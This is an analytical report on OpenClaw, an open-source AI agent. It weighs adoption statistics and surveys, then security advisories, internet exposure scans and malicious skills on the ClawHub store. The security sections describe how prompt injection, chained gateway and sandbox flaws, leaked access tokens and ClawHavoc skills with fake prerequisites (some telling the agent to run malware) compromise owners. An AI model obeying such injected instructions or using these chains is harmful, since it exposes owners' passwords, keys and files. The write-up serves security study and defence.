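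Li and colleagues also report more than 3 million monthly active users in April, citing OpenClaw's GitHub page and two compilations of statistics, from Gradually.ai and a site called OpenClawVPS. They say the compilations draw on GitHub, the web-traffic service Similarweb, download counts and similar sources. None of these counts active users of a program that people run on their own machines. The figure may be a reasonable guess, but its origin is unclear.

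In the same list, Li and colleagues also give 500,000 as both the number of running instances and the number exposed to the internet. Both figures can be right only if nearly every instance was exposed, which is unlikely because the software accepts only local connections by default.

They also report 2 million skill installations. If that figure and the 3 million users are both roughly right, at least a third of users had never installed a skill from the store, and the share would be higher because some people install several. The store is then unlikely to have attracted most users, though it may have mattered a great deal to some.

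Download counts can also overstate the number of users. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in one week, and the headline equates these downloads with people. But Rudolph writes that the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, or about three a week. At that pace, an installation that took every update would have been counted about three times in a week, and automated systems can add many more downloads.

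The figures from late summer and autumn 2026 conflict. Indexator showed 7.7 million monthly visits to OpenClaw's website, while in April Li and colleagues reported more than 30 million visitors a month. Curiosity had probably faded, but people who already have the software rarely need the website.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, has a usage page titled *OpenClaw*. In a copy that appears to date from the autumn, OpenClaw ranks ninth among apps for the day, and its ten most-used models processed about 11.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in a month. In CodeSOTA's *OpenClaw* (2026), a snapshot of the same service from 24 August, it ranks thirteenth, with 139.8 billion tokens over 30 days. At least one of the totals is probably wrong or measures something else, because an eightyfold rise would be odd with so small a change in rank.

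Even a correct token total would not give the number of users. An agent that keeps checking a mailbox uses tokens while its owner sleeps, and OpenRouter's figures exclude people who run a local model or connect directly to a model company. Still, the data suggest that substantial use continued after the initial excitement.

### Uptake inside companies

Li and colleagues contrast OpenClaw's popularity with its business adoption. They report that 400 companies, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, use LangGraph in production, while OpenClaw has "zero Fortune 500 customers". For OpenClaw, they cite the same two compilations, a chart of GitHub stars and the project's GitHub page. Neither a star chart nor a code repository can show which companies use a program.

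OpenClaw may also have no customers to count. Rudolph writes of it, "We are not selling anything here", and a company whose employees run free software is not a customer. The count of zero customers is therefore true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how many large companies had OpenClaw on their computers.

According to Li and colleagues' summary of vendor reports, Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw with primary work accounts, and Trend Micro told heads of corporate security to handle it as strictly as production servers. This advice would make sense if employees were installing OpenClaw without permission, but it does not show how many did. Both companies sell security products and benefit when employers worry about such installations.

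Some organisations adopted OpenClaw openly but added controls first. webhosting.today's *Four tiers of OpenClaw hosting* (2026) reports that more than 200 Chinese organisations in finance, government and manufacturing had tested, but not necessarily deployed, ClawPro, Tencent's platform for managing OpenClaw in companies. The United Nations University built its own corporate sign-in and ran OpenClaw in a hardened container. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which has an interest in more companies running agents, promotes NemoClaw, a corporate version built on OpenClaw's code, in *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization*.

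These organisations evidently wanted an agent that acts and were not drawn by unrestricted access, since they put effort into limiting what the agent could access.

### The surge in China

OpenClaw became a craze in China in March 2026. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) describes a queue outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers installed the software for visitors. Nearly 1,000 people came, according to the broadcaster CGTN. The queue included a retired aviation engineer, a nine-year-old and people who had flown in from Hangzhou. On the online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, sellers charged 100 to 500 yuan to install OpenClaw remotely.

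These scenes show demand well beyond programmers, but also that many people couldn't install the agent alone. Engineers, paid installers and cloud companies made it easy to start, and chat control may have made it easy to use afterwards. Five large cloud providers offered one-click deployment within weeks, and Tencent had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on its small rented servers. An agent on a rented server has full control of that server but doesn't automatically have access to the files on its owner's laptop. At least these users didn't need to give the agent broad access to their own computers to adopt it.

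China Innovation Watch argues that the cloud providers wanted to tie in customers, sell computing power and collect training data. The surge in adoption therefore came with both easier setup and heavy promotion.

Li and colleagues cite a 1,436 percent month-on-month rise in web traffic from China as evidence of a Chinese wave. They date the rise to March, but one source for their country figures is a compilation published on 11 March, so the comparison probably covers an earlier month. They also report rises of 992 percent for Germany and 1,259 percent for Canada, so the Chinese figure is less exceptional than it looks. The queues and cloud sign-ups are better evidence of a surge in China.

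China Innovation Watch gives a different reason for companies, one that concerns system access more than chat. It reports that large Chinese enterprises run more than 150 separate IT systems on average, and that about 60 percent of these are old platforms with no interface through which other software can connect. An agent that reads the screen and clicks like a person can still use them. It takes 15 to 30 seconds per step, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for an agent with a proper connection, but it may be the only option. This is a plausible case for broad access, although it is the outlet's explanation and not a survey of the companies.

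### Reasons that users gave

Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Those who found it intelligent, personalised and better than the alternatives had a more favourable attitude towards it, and this attitude was associated with a stronger intention to continue using it. Concerns about privacy, risk and opaque decisions were associated with distrust and a weaker intention to continue. On a five-point scale, perceived intelligence averaged 3.92, the highest score, and perceived risk averaged 3.18.

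The questionnaire had no questions about chat apps, system access or skills. A respondent who agreed that OpenClaw "provides greater benefits than alternative tools" might have been thinking of any of these, or of the quality of the underlying model. Everyone in the sample had already tried the software, so the survey provides little evidence about why people started using it.

Of Du's respondents, 59.2 percent had a postgraduate degree, and 63.3 percent were students, academics or researchers. A postgraduate degree does not necessarily indicate technical skill, but the sample does not represent the general public, partly because Du recruited some respondents through online communities for AI tools.

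Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names. They used a language model to select first-person accounts and label what the writer cared about, which left 73,093 posts. Of the posts concerned with the agent's ability to work on its own, 77.3 percent described that value as met, compared with 42.8 percent for equitable access, which includes setup and the skill required.

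The posts suggest that people liked having the agent act for them but often struggled to get it running. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because someone whose installation goes smoothly has little reason to post about it. The labels are also imperfect, and Ma and colleagues checked them on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories. Still, the result is consistent with the use of paid installers in China and the project's later push for simpler installation.

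"Accessible" is therefore a relative term. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* notes that earlier frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph required users to write code, and OpenClaw was clearly easier. But Linux Journal's *OpenClaw in 2026* describes consumer use as secondary to business and technical use. Rudolph reports that most people first encounter OpenClaw in its browser app. If that was already true in January, the chat interface may have mattered more for publicity and daily use than for getting started.

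### Publicity and better models

Most of the features predate the sudden growth of late January, so publicity is one possible cause. *Agents Unleashed* links the growth to a post on Hacker News, a technology news site where users submit and rank links. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in the same few days and also drew wide attention. Many people may have starred OpenClaw because it was getting so much attention.

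Better models may also explain OpenClaw's growth. In *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, Kahn (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew rapidly in the same months. Codex attracted those users without WhatsApp or ClawHub, which suggests that demand for agents was rising generally, perhaps because models had become good enough to finish longer tasks. However, Codex mainly serves programmers, so its growth does not show what brought other people to OpenClaw.

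### Data that could separate the causes

According to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026), the new setup in version 2.0, released on 30 August, finds ChatGPT or Claude sign-ins already on the machine and checks that the chosen model answers before saving it. A jump in new installations after the release could suggest that setup had been holding people back, but a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate that effect, because the release also changed memory, skills, security and much else, and brought a fresh round of news coverage.

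A cleaner test would randomly give new users the old or the new setup and count how many still used the agent a month later. A similar test for system access could start half of new users in a sandbox that reaches only the folders and accounts they select, with the chat interface unchanged. If they stayed at the same rate as users with full access, full access would not be what kept people using the agent. The project would need users' consent to collect this data because the software runs on their own machines.

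The most useful measure of the store's effect on adoption would be the share of active users who run at least one ClawHub skill, and how many of them stop using OpenClaw when the store is unavailable. Daily installations by city and country would help measure the effect of publicity, since events such as the one in Shenzhen had known dates and places. A rise in use after a new model became available, with the agent unchanged, would show the effect of better models. A survey could also include two groups that Du's sample leaves out: people who decided against OpenClaw and people who gave up during installation.

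## Code audits and internet scans

Published advisories identify the part of OpenClaw that failed and often link to the change that fixed it, so they can help test whether its flaws follow from its design, as Li and colleagues argue. If they do, the flaws should be hard to fix without giving up some chat control, system access or openness, whereas avoidable mistakes by the developers should be fixable with little loss to users.

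### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. For representative cases, it also compares the code before and after the fix. Much of the detailed analysis still describes a February snapshot of 190 advisories, so its subtotals often differ from the overall counts.

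Suwansathit and colleagues sort the advisories by attack surface, meaning the part of the system where an attacker can interfere. They also divide an attack into six stages: the attacker gets something into the system, changes what the model is trying to do, has the agent act on it, obtains passwords or keys, gains further privileges and finally does the damage. Five stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They added the second stage, which they call context manipulation, because ordinary software has no equivalent. Combining surface and stage shows when each surface matters. For example, a flaw in a chat connection can let an attacker in, while a flaw in the sandbox helps an attacker who already controls the agent. They count the advisories only by surface.

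| Attack surface | Advisories, February 2026 | Advisories, April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools, such as file access and the browser | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
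| Operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Link to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway and the chat connections account for 51 percent of the advisories. The gateway also has the most serious ones, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity flaws. Skills and the text that the model reads account for only 8 percent, but this share is a poor measure of their danger because OpenClaw closes most reports of prompt injection without action and mostly leaves flaws in individual skills to the skills' authors.

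OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging services through separate pieces of code, many of which contained the same mistake: they let owners approve senders by display name or username, which people can change. On Nextcloud Talk, an office chat service, if an owner had approved "alice", any other user could get in by changing their display name to "alice". On Telegram, if an approved friend gave up their username, whoever claimed it next would inherit the friend's access. Thirteen advisories in the February snapshot describe this mistake. The developers had deliberately accepted names as a convenience, and the project's automatic tests confirmed that the feature worked.

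The repaired code accepts only the permanent ID that the service assigns to each account. For Telegram, OpenClaw also added a tool that replaces each username in an owner's settings with the matching ID. The repair took very little away from owners. Developers could make the mistake separately for each of the 15 chat services they supported, but letting owners control the agent by chat did not require it. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

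OpenClaw's rules on commands failed because it checked a command's text, which the operating system could interpret differently. As a result, some commands ran without the approval they needed.

OpenClaw runs its sandbox with Docker, a program for managing containers, and used to pass the sandbox settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could give the container access to the host computer. One repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation had come from Docker's defaults rather than from anything OpenClaw enforced. Checking the settings doesn't inconvenience most owners, since few have a reason to open the sandbox to the host.

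Suwansathit and colleagues blame the architecture, but not the features that Li and colleagues blame. They find that each part of OpenClaw applies its own rules about whom and what to trust, instead of a shared set. The security company Endor Labs likewise traced several flaws to checks that were missing at every stage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. Chat control and system access don't require scattered checks, but a hurried project that adds one chat service after another is likely to end up with them. The wish to make the agent easy to reach may therefore have contributed indirectly to the flaws.

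### What advisory counts measure

The number of advisories depends on how many people are looking. People filed 73 between 31 January and 16 February, 150 in the rest of February and 247 from March to mid-April. AISLE, a security company, checked the credits on 73 published advisories, apparently those from the first period, and found many separate reporters, although Suwansathit and colleagues call that wave a coordinated audit. AISLE had 15 credits, and the next most active reporter had nine. AISLE searches code with an AI system and says the system also found 12 flaws with CVE numbers in OpenSSL, a long-established encryption library. Tools like this can raise the count for any program they examine.

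In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw reports that it received 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It published 14 of the 109 that reporters had marked critical. The project decides what is valid, so these figures are not neutral, but independent researchers also found many weak reports. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's repository and kept 180 that described a concrete concern.

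Akhond and colleagues added 162 Reddit posts and classified the weaknesses in both sets. They found 521 instances of 59 types, and about 35 percent concerned access control, meaning who may do what. They treat these as reported concerns and do not claim an attacker could exploit each one. But many of the reports come from people running the software, and the reports broadly match the advisories, which mostly concern the gateway and chat connections.

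The share of each category in the advisory study also changed as the search went on. Rules on commands were the largest category in February, with 24 percent, but fell to third by April, even though 31 new advisories had appeared. Researchers had found flaws faster elsewhere, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the code had improved.

Even the totals depend on the tracker. Li and colleagues report more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs in the five months after OpenClaw took off, whereas the project itself had published 535 advisories by 30 April. A fair comparison with Hermes or n8n would require searching each program about as thoroughly. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which includes a review of OpenClaw's code from February, describes OpenClaw as highly representative because companies often copy or adapt such projects for their own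 agents. If so, some closed products may contain similar flaws that outsiders cannot count.

### How separate flaws combine

Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct one attack from three fixes to OpenClaw. The attacker would first get the agent to call a tool with the address of a server the attacker controlled. OpenClaw would treat that server as its own gateway and send it an access token, which works like a password. With the token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway as an operator. OpenClaw limited which commands an operator could run, but it also let the operator change those limits remotely. After changing them, the attacker could run any command with the full privileges of the host process.

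None of the advisories involved had a critical rating. The developers of the different parts had assumed that the agent would supply only safe addresses, and that anyone allowed to run commands could also be allowed to edit the rules for commands. These assumptions were reasonable as long as everyone else behaved. Suwansathit and colleagues call the attack unauthenticated because the attacker starts without a password, but the attacker still needs a way to influence the agent, such as prompt injection, and normally a gateway they can reach.

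A sandbox may not stop such a chain. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes four flaws that the security company Cyera found and named Claw Chain. The attack starts when a malicious plugin or a prompt injection runs code inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw supports. Two of the flaws let the attacker read passwords and other files outside the sandbox. A third gives the attacker the owner's powers, because OpenClaw accepted a caller's claim to be the owner without checking it against the login. The fourth lets the attacker write files outside the sandbox and plant a backdoor. OpenClaw fixed all four in version 2026.4.22.

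Because flaws can be chained in this way, one with a moderate rating may complete a serious attack, so the ratings can understate the danger. But an attacker may need three or four flaws for one attack, so the count of 470 advisories can overstate the number of ways into a computer.

### CVE-2026-25253

One flaw was enough to give an attacker control of the agent. Owners can manage OpenClaw through a browser page, which connects to the gateway with a saved access token. Before version 2026.1.29, a link could set which gateway the page connected to. The page connected and sent the token as soon as it opened, without confirmation, so an attacker's link could send the token to the attacker's server.

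GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public database of advisories, reports that an attacker with the token could connect to the owner's gateway, change the sandbox and tool settings and run privileged actions. The owner only had to click a link or visit a malicious site. A gateway that accepted only local connections was vulnerable too, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection.

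The token is harmful because it unlocks OpenClaw's gateway, which controls an agent that can run commands with the owner's permissions. The attacker could therefore reach the owner's files, saved passwords and connected accounts. The gateway runs as a daemon, so it is available even when the owner isn't using the agent. The token also let the attacker change the settings meant to contain the agent. If the gateway ran under a restricted account, the attacker would still control the agent but could reach far less of the computer.

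The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. On 3 February, the American cybersecurity agency CISA rated its technical impact as "total", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The agency listed exploitation as "proof of concept", which means a working demonstration existed but does not imply that attackers were using it.

Li and colleagues call CVE-2026-25253 ClawJacked, but that is the name of a different flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) carries the official description by MITRE, which assigned the number, and it matches GitLab's account of a page that sends out its token. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes ClawJacked, which researchers at the security company Oasis discovered. In that attack, a malicious website used the visitor's browser to connect to the gateway on the same computer and guess its password. OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-25253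 in version 2026.1.29 and ClawJacked in 2026.2.25.

Suwansathit and colleagues confuse a different pair of flaws. They cite the advisory for CVE-2026-25253 when describing the tool that connects to an attacker's server, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) lists the same code change under a separate number, with a fix in version 2026.2.14. All three flaws can give an attacker control of the gateway, but the January fix left owners who installed it open to the other two.

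In both CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked, a website used the owner's browser to bypass the gateway's restriction to local connections. SOUL.md's *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026) reports a similar flaw from March in gateways behind a proxy. The restriction relies on local programs being more trustworthy than remote ones, but a browser runs code from every site its owner visits. Oasis notes that ClawJacked needed no plugins or skill store. These attacks are good evidence that system access and a convenient control page can together cause serious harm, even if the owner never installs a skill.

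### The Trail of Bits audit

The software auditing company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI started for open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers searching code with AI models, then separating real flaws from plausible false alarms. In the first week, they filed 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review findings before passing them to a project's maintainers and also help develop repairs.

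OpenClaw announced on its blog that the audit was complete. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that post, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The project handled them in 27 private advisories and fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

A recurring problem, much like the one with Hardy's compiler, was that permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. For example, a colleague may be allowed to ask the agent questions but not to change files. The agent passes part of the colleague's request to a second agent without identifying who made it. If the second agent defaults to the owner's permissions, the colleague can change files.

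Another group of flaws arose because OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing, so different parts of the program could reach different decisions about it. In other cases, including two of the flaws in Claw Chain, OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used another.

The audit also found that a running task could keep access after its owner had withdrawn it. This matters more for an agent than for most programs because an agent may work for hours or watch a mailbox for months, and its permissions may change in that time. The agent therefore has to recheck them during the task. The lesson from the audit was that withdrawn access should end immediately, even for work in progress.

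The lack of critical findings is encouraging, since OpenClaw had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. Months of repairs have probably removed some of the worst flaws. But different people searched for different things in the two periods, and an audit cannot show how many flaws remain. The sponsor, OpenAI, is also not neutral, because it supports OpenClaw with computing power and employs Steinberger, although this does not give Trail of Bits an obvious reason to overlook a critical flaw.

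### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's maintainers say that many reports misunderstand the product, which they designed for one trusted person per agent. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger mocks reports that treat the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw in itself. His objection is reasonable, because the program's purpose is to run commands for its owner. Suwansathit and colleagues count only advisories, so their figures largely avoid this problem.

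The one-operator model is also a useful standard for judging particular flaws. CVE-2026-25253 violated it because the victim could be a careful person running the agent alone. The display-name flaws also violated it because they let a stranger pass for the one trusted person. Prompt injection exposes a weakness in the one-operator model itself. Even an agent with one operator has an inbox containing text by hundreds of other people, and trusting the operator doesn't make their messages safe.

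For shared use, Steinberger recommends turning the sandbox on and giving groups that do not trust one another separate agents and credentials. This advice is sound and follows from the design, but someone who chose OpenClaw because it was easy to set up must then decide which colleagues to separate and maintain an agent for each group.

The project has also been moving towards shared use. Its blog promotes OpenClaw Multiplayer for teamwork and OpenClaw Enterprise for sensitive environments. Version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions, where owners can let others read, suggest changes or take part. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the developers state plainly that these controls are not a security boundary. However, people who see separate settings for reading and taking part may reasonably assume that OpenClaw enforces them against a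 hostile colleague. As the project encourages more sharing, it has less justification for dismissing reports about shared agents as misuse.

The one-operator model is even less reassuring when the gateway is open to the internet. The owner may still be the only intended user, but anyone can try to connect, so the login has to distinguish the owner from everyone else. Most of the gateway flaws in the advisory study matter more when the gateway is exposed.

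Steinberger also acknowledges that when the project tightened its lists of approved senders and commands, it accepted that some functions would stop working for people with a single machine. He adds that most of the hardening addressed threats from multiple users, which most owners never face. Some security repairs therefore reduced convenience, as Li and colleagues would predict, but the repair for display names shows that this was not always necessary.

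### How scans find exposed instances

Search engines such as Censys and Shodan send requests to addresses across the internet and store the replies. Researchers can find OpenClaw's control pages by searching these records for something the pages have in common, such as a title or the small icon in the browser tab. They do not need to log in to the computers hosting the pages, or even contact them.

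The number of exposed instances a scan finds depends heavily on the search term. The security company SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by title but 40,214 by icon, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, based on a search for two page titles that contained the project's earlier names. That search would have missed any page that already had a different title. A Shodan search reported by the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) in February found only 4,765.

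Researchers also count different things. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, and 23,505 had an active control panel. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 instances for the security company Bitsight, but this is the total seen between 27 January and 8 February. Such a total includes instances that disappeared after a day and may count a computer twice if its address changed.

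The figure of 500,000, which Li and colleagues repeat, has a weaker basis. Claw Times traces it to Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, who ran a live Censys search during an interview with the news site VentureBeat. He said he had found 230,000 instances a week earlier and now saw "almost half a million". Yet the blog longform.social reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, at about the same time. If both figures are right, Maor's search was probably broader and included pages or services that were not OpenClaw control panels.

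*OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, describes a public list with an even higher count of 605,904 instances, more than half of them in China. The same page promotes a commercial service for running agents securely. Without a description of how the list's operators identified instances, the figure deserves less weight than the Censys counts, which at least come from a known type of search.

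A more recent count also makes half a million look doubtful. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports Censys data from October showing that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63 percent in nine months. ClawBeat's AI-generated summary of the article gives a count of more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. If Censys counted in a similar way in March and October, that number fell slightly while exposure of AI software overall rose. Tens of thousands seems a reasonable estimate for both dates.

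The same summary lists nearly 114,000 exposed instances of n8n, about 77,000 of which ran versions with critical vulnerabilities. This weakens the claim that OpenClaw's features explain its exposure, because Li and colleagues put n8n in their highest security class, yet it has about twice as many exposed instances. The comparison is imperfect, since people often install n8n on a server so that they and other programs can reach it over the network. Still, the n8n figures show that role-based permissions and audit logs do not make owners install updates, and that many people leave server software exposed even when no chat app or open skill store contributes to the exposure.

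### From exposure to compromise

An exposed control page may still have access controls. Most of the instances in the January count required an access token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. A page title or icon does not show whether the password is strong. Device search engines also differ in how far they test a service. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) found that Shodan tried to get into almost every type of service in the study, while Censys did not try to log in to file servers and so could not report which ones lacked a password.

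SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of its 40,214 instances, about 32 percent, as open to remote code execution, which means an outsider could run commands on the computer. The figures that Li and colleagues cite imply only 3 percent, with more than 15,000 exploitable instances out of half a million. Since the two counts of exploitable instances are similar, the difference comes almost entirely from the totals, and the 3 percent figure is too low if half a million is an overestimate.

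Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that 63 percent of the deployments were vulnerable in some way and that SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, which the magazine presents as a sign that attackers were already gaining access. The 549 cases deserve investigation, but they do not establish that 549 agents were compromised. An earlier breach at the same address may have happened before the owner installed OpenClaw or, on a rented server, to a previous customer.

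According to Mynavi News, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly opened unprotected control pages and obtained private conversations and the keys to Anthropic, Telegram and Slack accounts. An attacker who found these pages could have done the same. O'Reilly's examples do not show how common such pages were.

### Was the gateway open by default?

According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard claims that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. But Censys, describing the end of January, and Oasis, describing late February, both say that the gateway accepted only connections from the same computer unless the owner changed the setting. OpenClaw's own description of the gateway matches theirs.

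On balance, the evidence therefore favours a local default, at least for an ordinary installation on a personal computer. SecurityScorecard may have meant containers or ready-made cloud installations, where whoever prepares the package can choose a different setting.

O'Reilly found another way owners could expose a gateway without meaning to. OpenClaw had a login procedure, but by default it automatically approved connections from the same computer. Many people who run a program on a server put a reverse proxy in front of it, which is software that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. Every request then appeared to come from the same computer, so OpenClaw let strangers in without a password, even though the gateway was still listening only locally, as the documentation promised. Automatic approval is convenient on a laptop, and O'Reilly considered it suitable there, but it became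 dangerous when owners moved the same setup to a server. He advised them to set a password or specify which proxies OpenClaw should trust.

### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 addresses the most obvious form of this mistake. According to Help Net Security, its setup stops any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, before changing anything on the machine. Owners can still make an instance available over the internet, but they have to protect it with a login. The release also made setup easier, which is a small counterexample to the idea that easy-to-use software must have unsafe defaults.

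The change does not protect against a stolen token or a flaw in the login, and it does little for people who never update. Claw Times points out that OpenClaw has no central way to patch every copy, so each owner or administrator has to install updates. A forgotten instance on a rented server may still be running the version it was set up with.

Other convenience features in 2.0 create smaller risks. The browser app keeps an unencrypted copy of recent conversation on the computer so that it can start faster, and other people who use the same browser profile may be able to read it. Incognito conversations leave no normal transcript, but the agent can still change files and contact outside services during them, and whoever operates the gateway can watch.

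The sandbox appears to remain off unless the owner enables it. Steinberger's advice that companies and groups should "turn on sandboxing" implies that it was off by default in the spring, and Help Net Security mentions no change in its account of 2.0. The new setup makes it harder for a stranger to reach the agent, but the agent probably still has as much access to the owner's files as before. Under the default settings, someone who gets past the login or injects instructions through an email could still do about as much damage as in January.

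## Audits of skill stores

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill does not have to get past OpenClaw's login or hide instructions in an email, because the owner installs the skill and wants the agent to follow it. The safer setup in version 2.0 therefore does little against this kind of attack. ClawHub is easier to study than private installations because anyone can download and read its skills. Researchers have done so repeatedly since February 2026, and their estimates of the share of malicious skills range from 0.3 to about 17 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they counted and when.

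### How ClawHavoc worked

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent for part of the work and checked every finding himself. Koi judged 341 skills malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A ClawHavoc skill looked like an ordinary add-on, such as a tool for summarising YouTube videos. Under "Prerequisites", the attackers listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. They told Windows users to download it from GitHub and Mac users to paste a command into Terminal, the program for typing commands. The helper was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Criminals can rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

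According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, the attackers wrote 500 to 700 lines of documentation to go with their skills, probably with the help of AI, and put the false prerequisite among the setup steps. People who use AI tools often have to install extra components, so one more did not seem odd. The attackers also chose subjects that would attract people with something worth stealing. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, and another 29 skills had names that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool.

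Attackers could publish skills easily because ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account, The Hacker News reports. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that they also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above genuine ones. An owner who picked the most popular skill as a precaution could therefore have been more likely to get a malicious one.

ClawHavoc is strong evidence about the danger of an open store but weaker evidence about the other two features that Li and colleagues blame. An owner who pasted the command into Terminal ran the malware with the permissions of their own account, whatever limits they had set for the agent, so sandboxing the agent would not have helped. However, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes early skills that instructed the agent to run the command. In those cases the agent's access mattered,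 and a sandbox could have contained much of the damage.

Antiy CERT argues that engineers often fall for this kind of trick, because people without technical skills may not be able to open a command window at all. The argument is plausible, though Antiy CERT gives no count of victims. An agent that runs the command for its owner removes this accidental protection, so an easy chat interface combined with system access may have exposed people who could not have followed the instructions themselves. Store audits cannot show how often this happened, because they examine skills and not the computers of people who installed them.

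Other malicious skills mostly used the same method. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 (86.3 percent) required a false prerequisite. Only a few of the skills in Koi's audit attacked without one. Two were working search tools for the betting site Polymarket that also gave the attacker control of the computer when someone ran a search. Another offered weather forecasts while it sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address. The owner only had to install these three skills and use them normally, so they relied on the agent's access to files and commands.

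### Why the counts differ

Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9 percent of the store at the end of January. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware flagged the same campaign. The count of 386 associated with him matches Antiy CERT's timeline, in which seven accounts released 386 malicious skills in the wave that began on 31 January. This count covers one wave of uploads and has no matching total for the store, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

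The largest count, 1,184, also comes from Antiy CERT. It covers every malicious package that had appeared on ClawHub up to 5 February, including those the store had already removed. Adding the 3,498 skills left after the removals gives a total of about 4,700, of which the malicious packages make up roughly a quarter. Their true share of everything published was probably somewhat lower, because this total omits any harmless skills that had also disappeared. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 packages as "roughly 20% of listed skills", but ClawHub had removed most of them by 5 February, so that figure cannot be right for the skills listed on that date.

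The total of 1,184 is older than the count of 824, although Li and colleagues present it as a later figure, reached as the investigation widened. They credit the 824 to the security company Bitdefender, but it comes from Koi, which updated its audit on 16 February. The store had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the 824 made up at most 7.7 percent of it. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that around 17 percent of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February were malicious, but doesn't say how many it analysed. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* mentions about 5,000 third-party skills. If the company analysed all of them, 17 percent would be about 850, which is close enough to 824 to explain how someone might have confused the two companies' figures.

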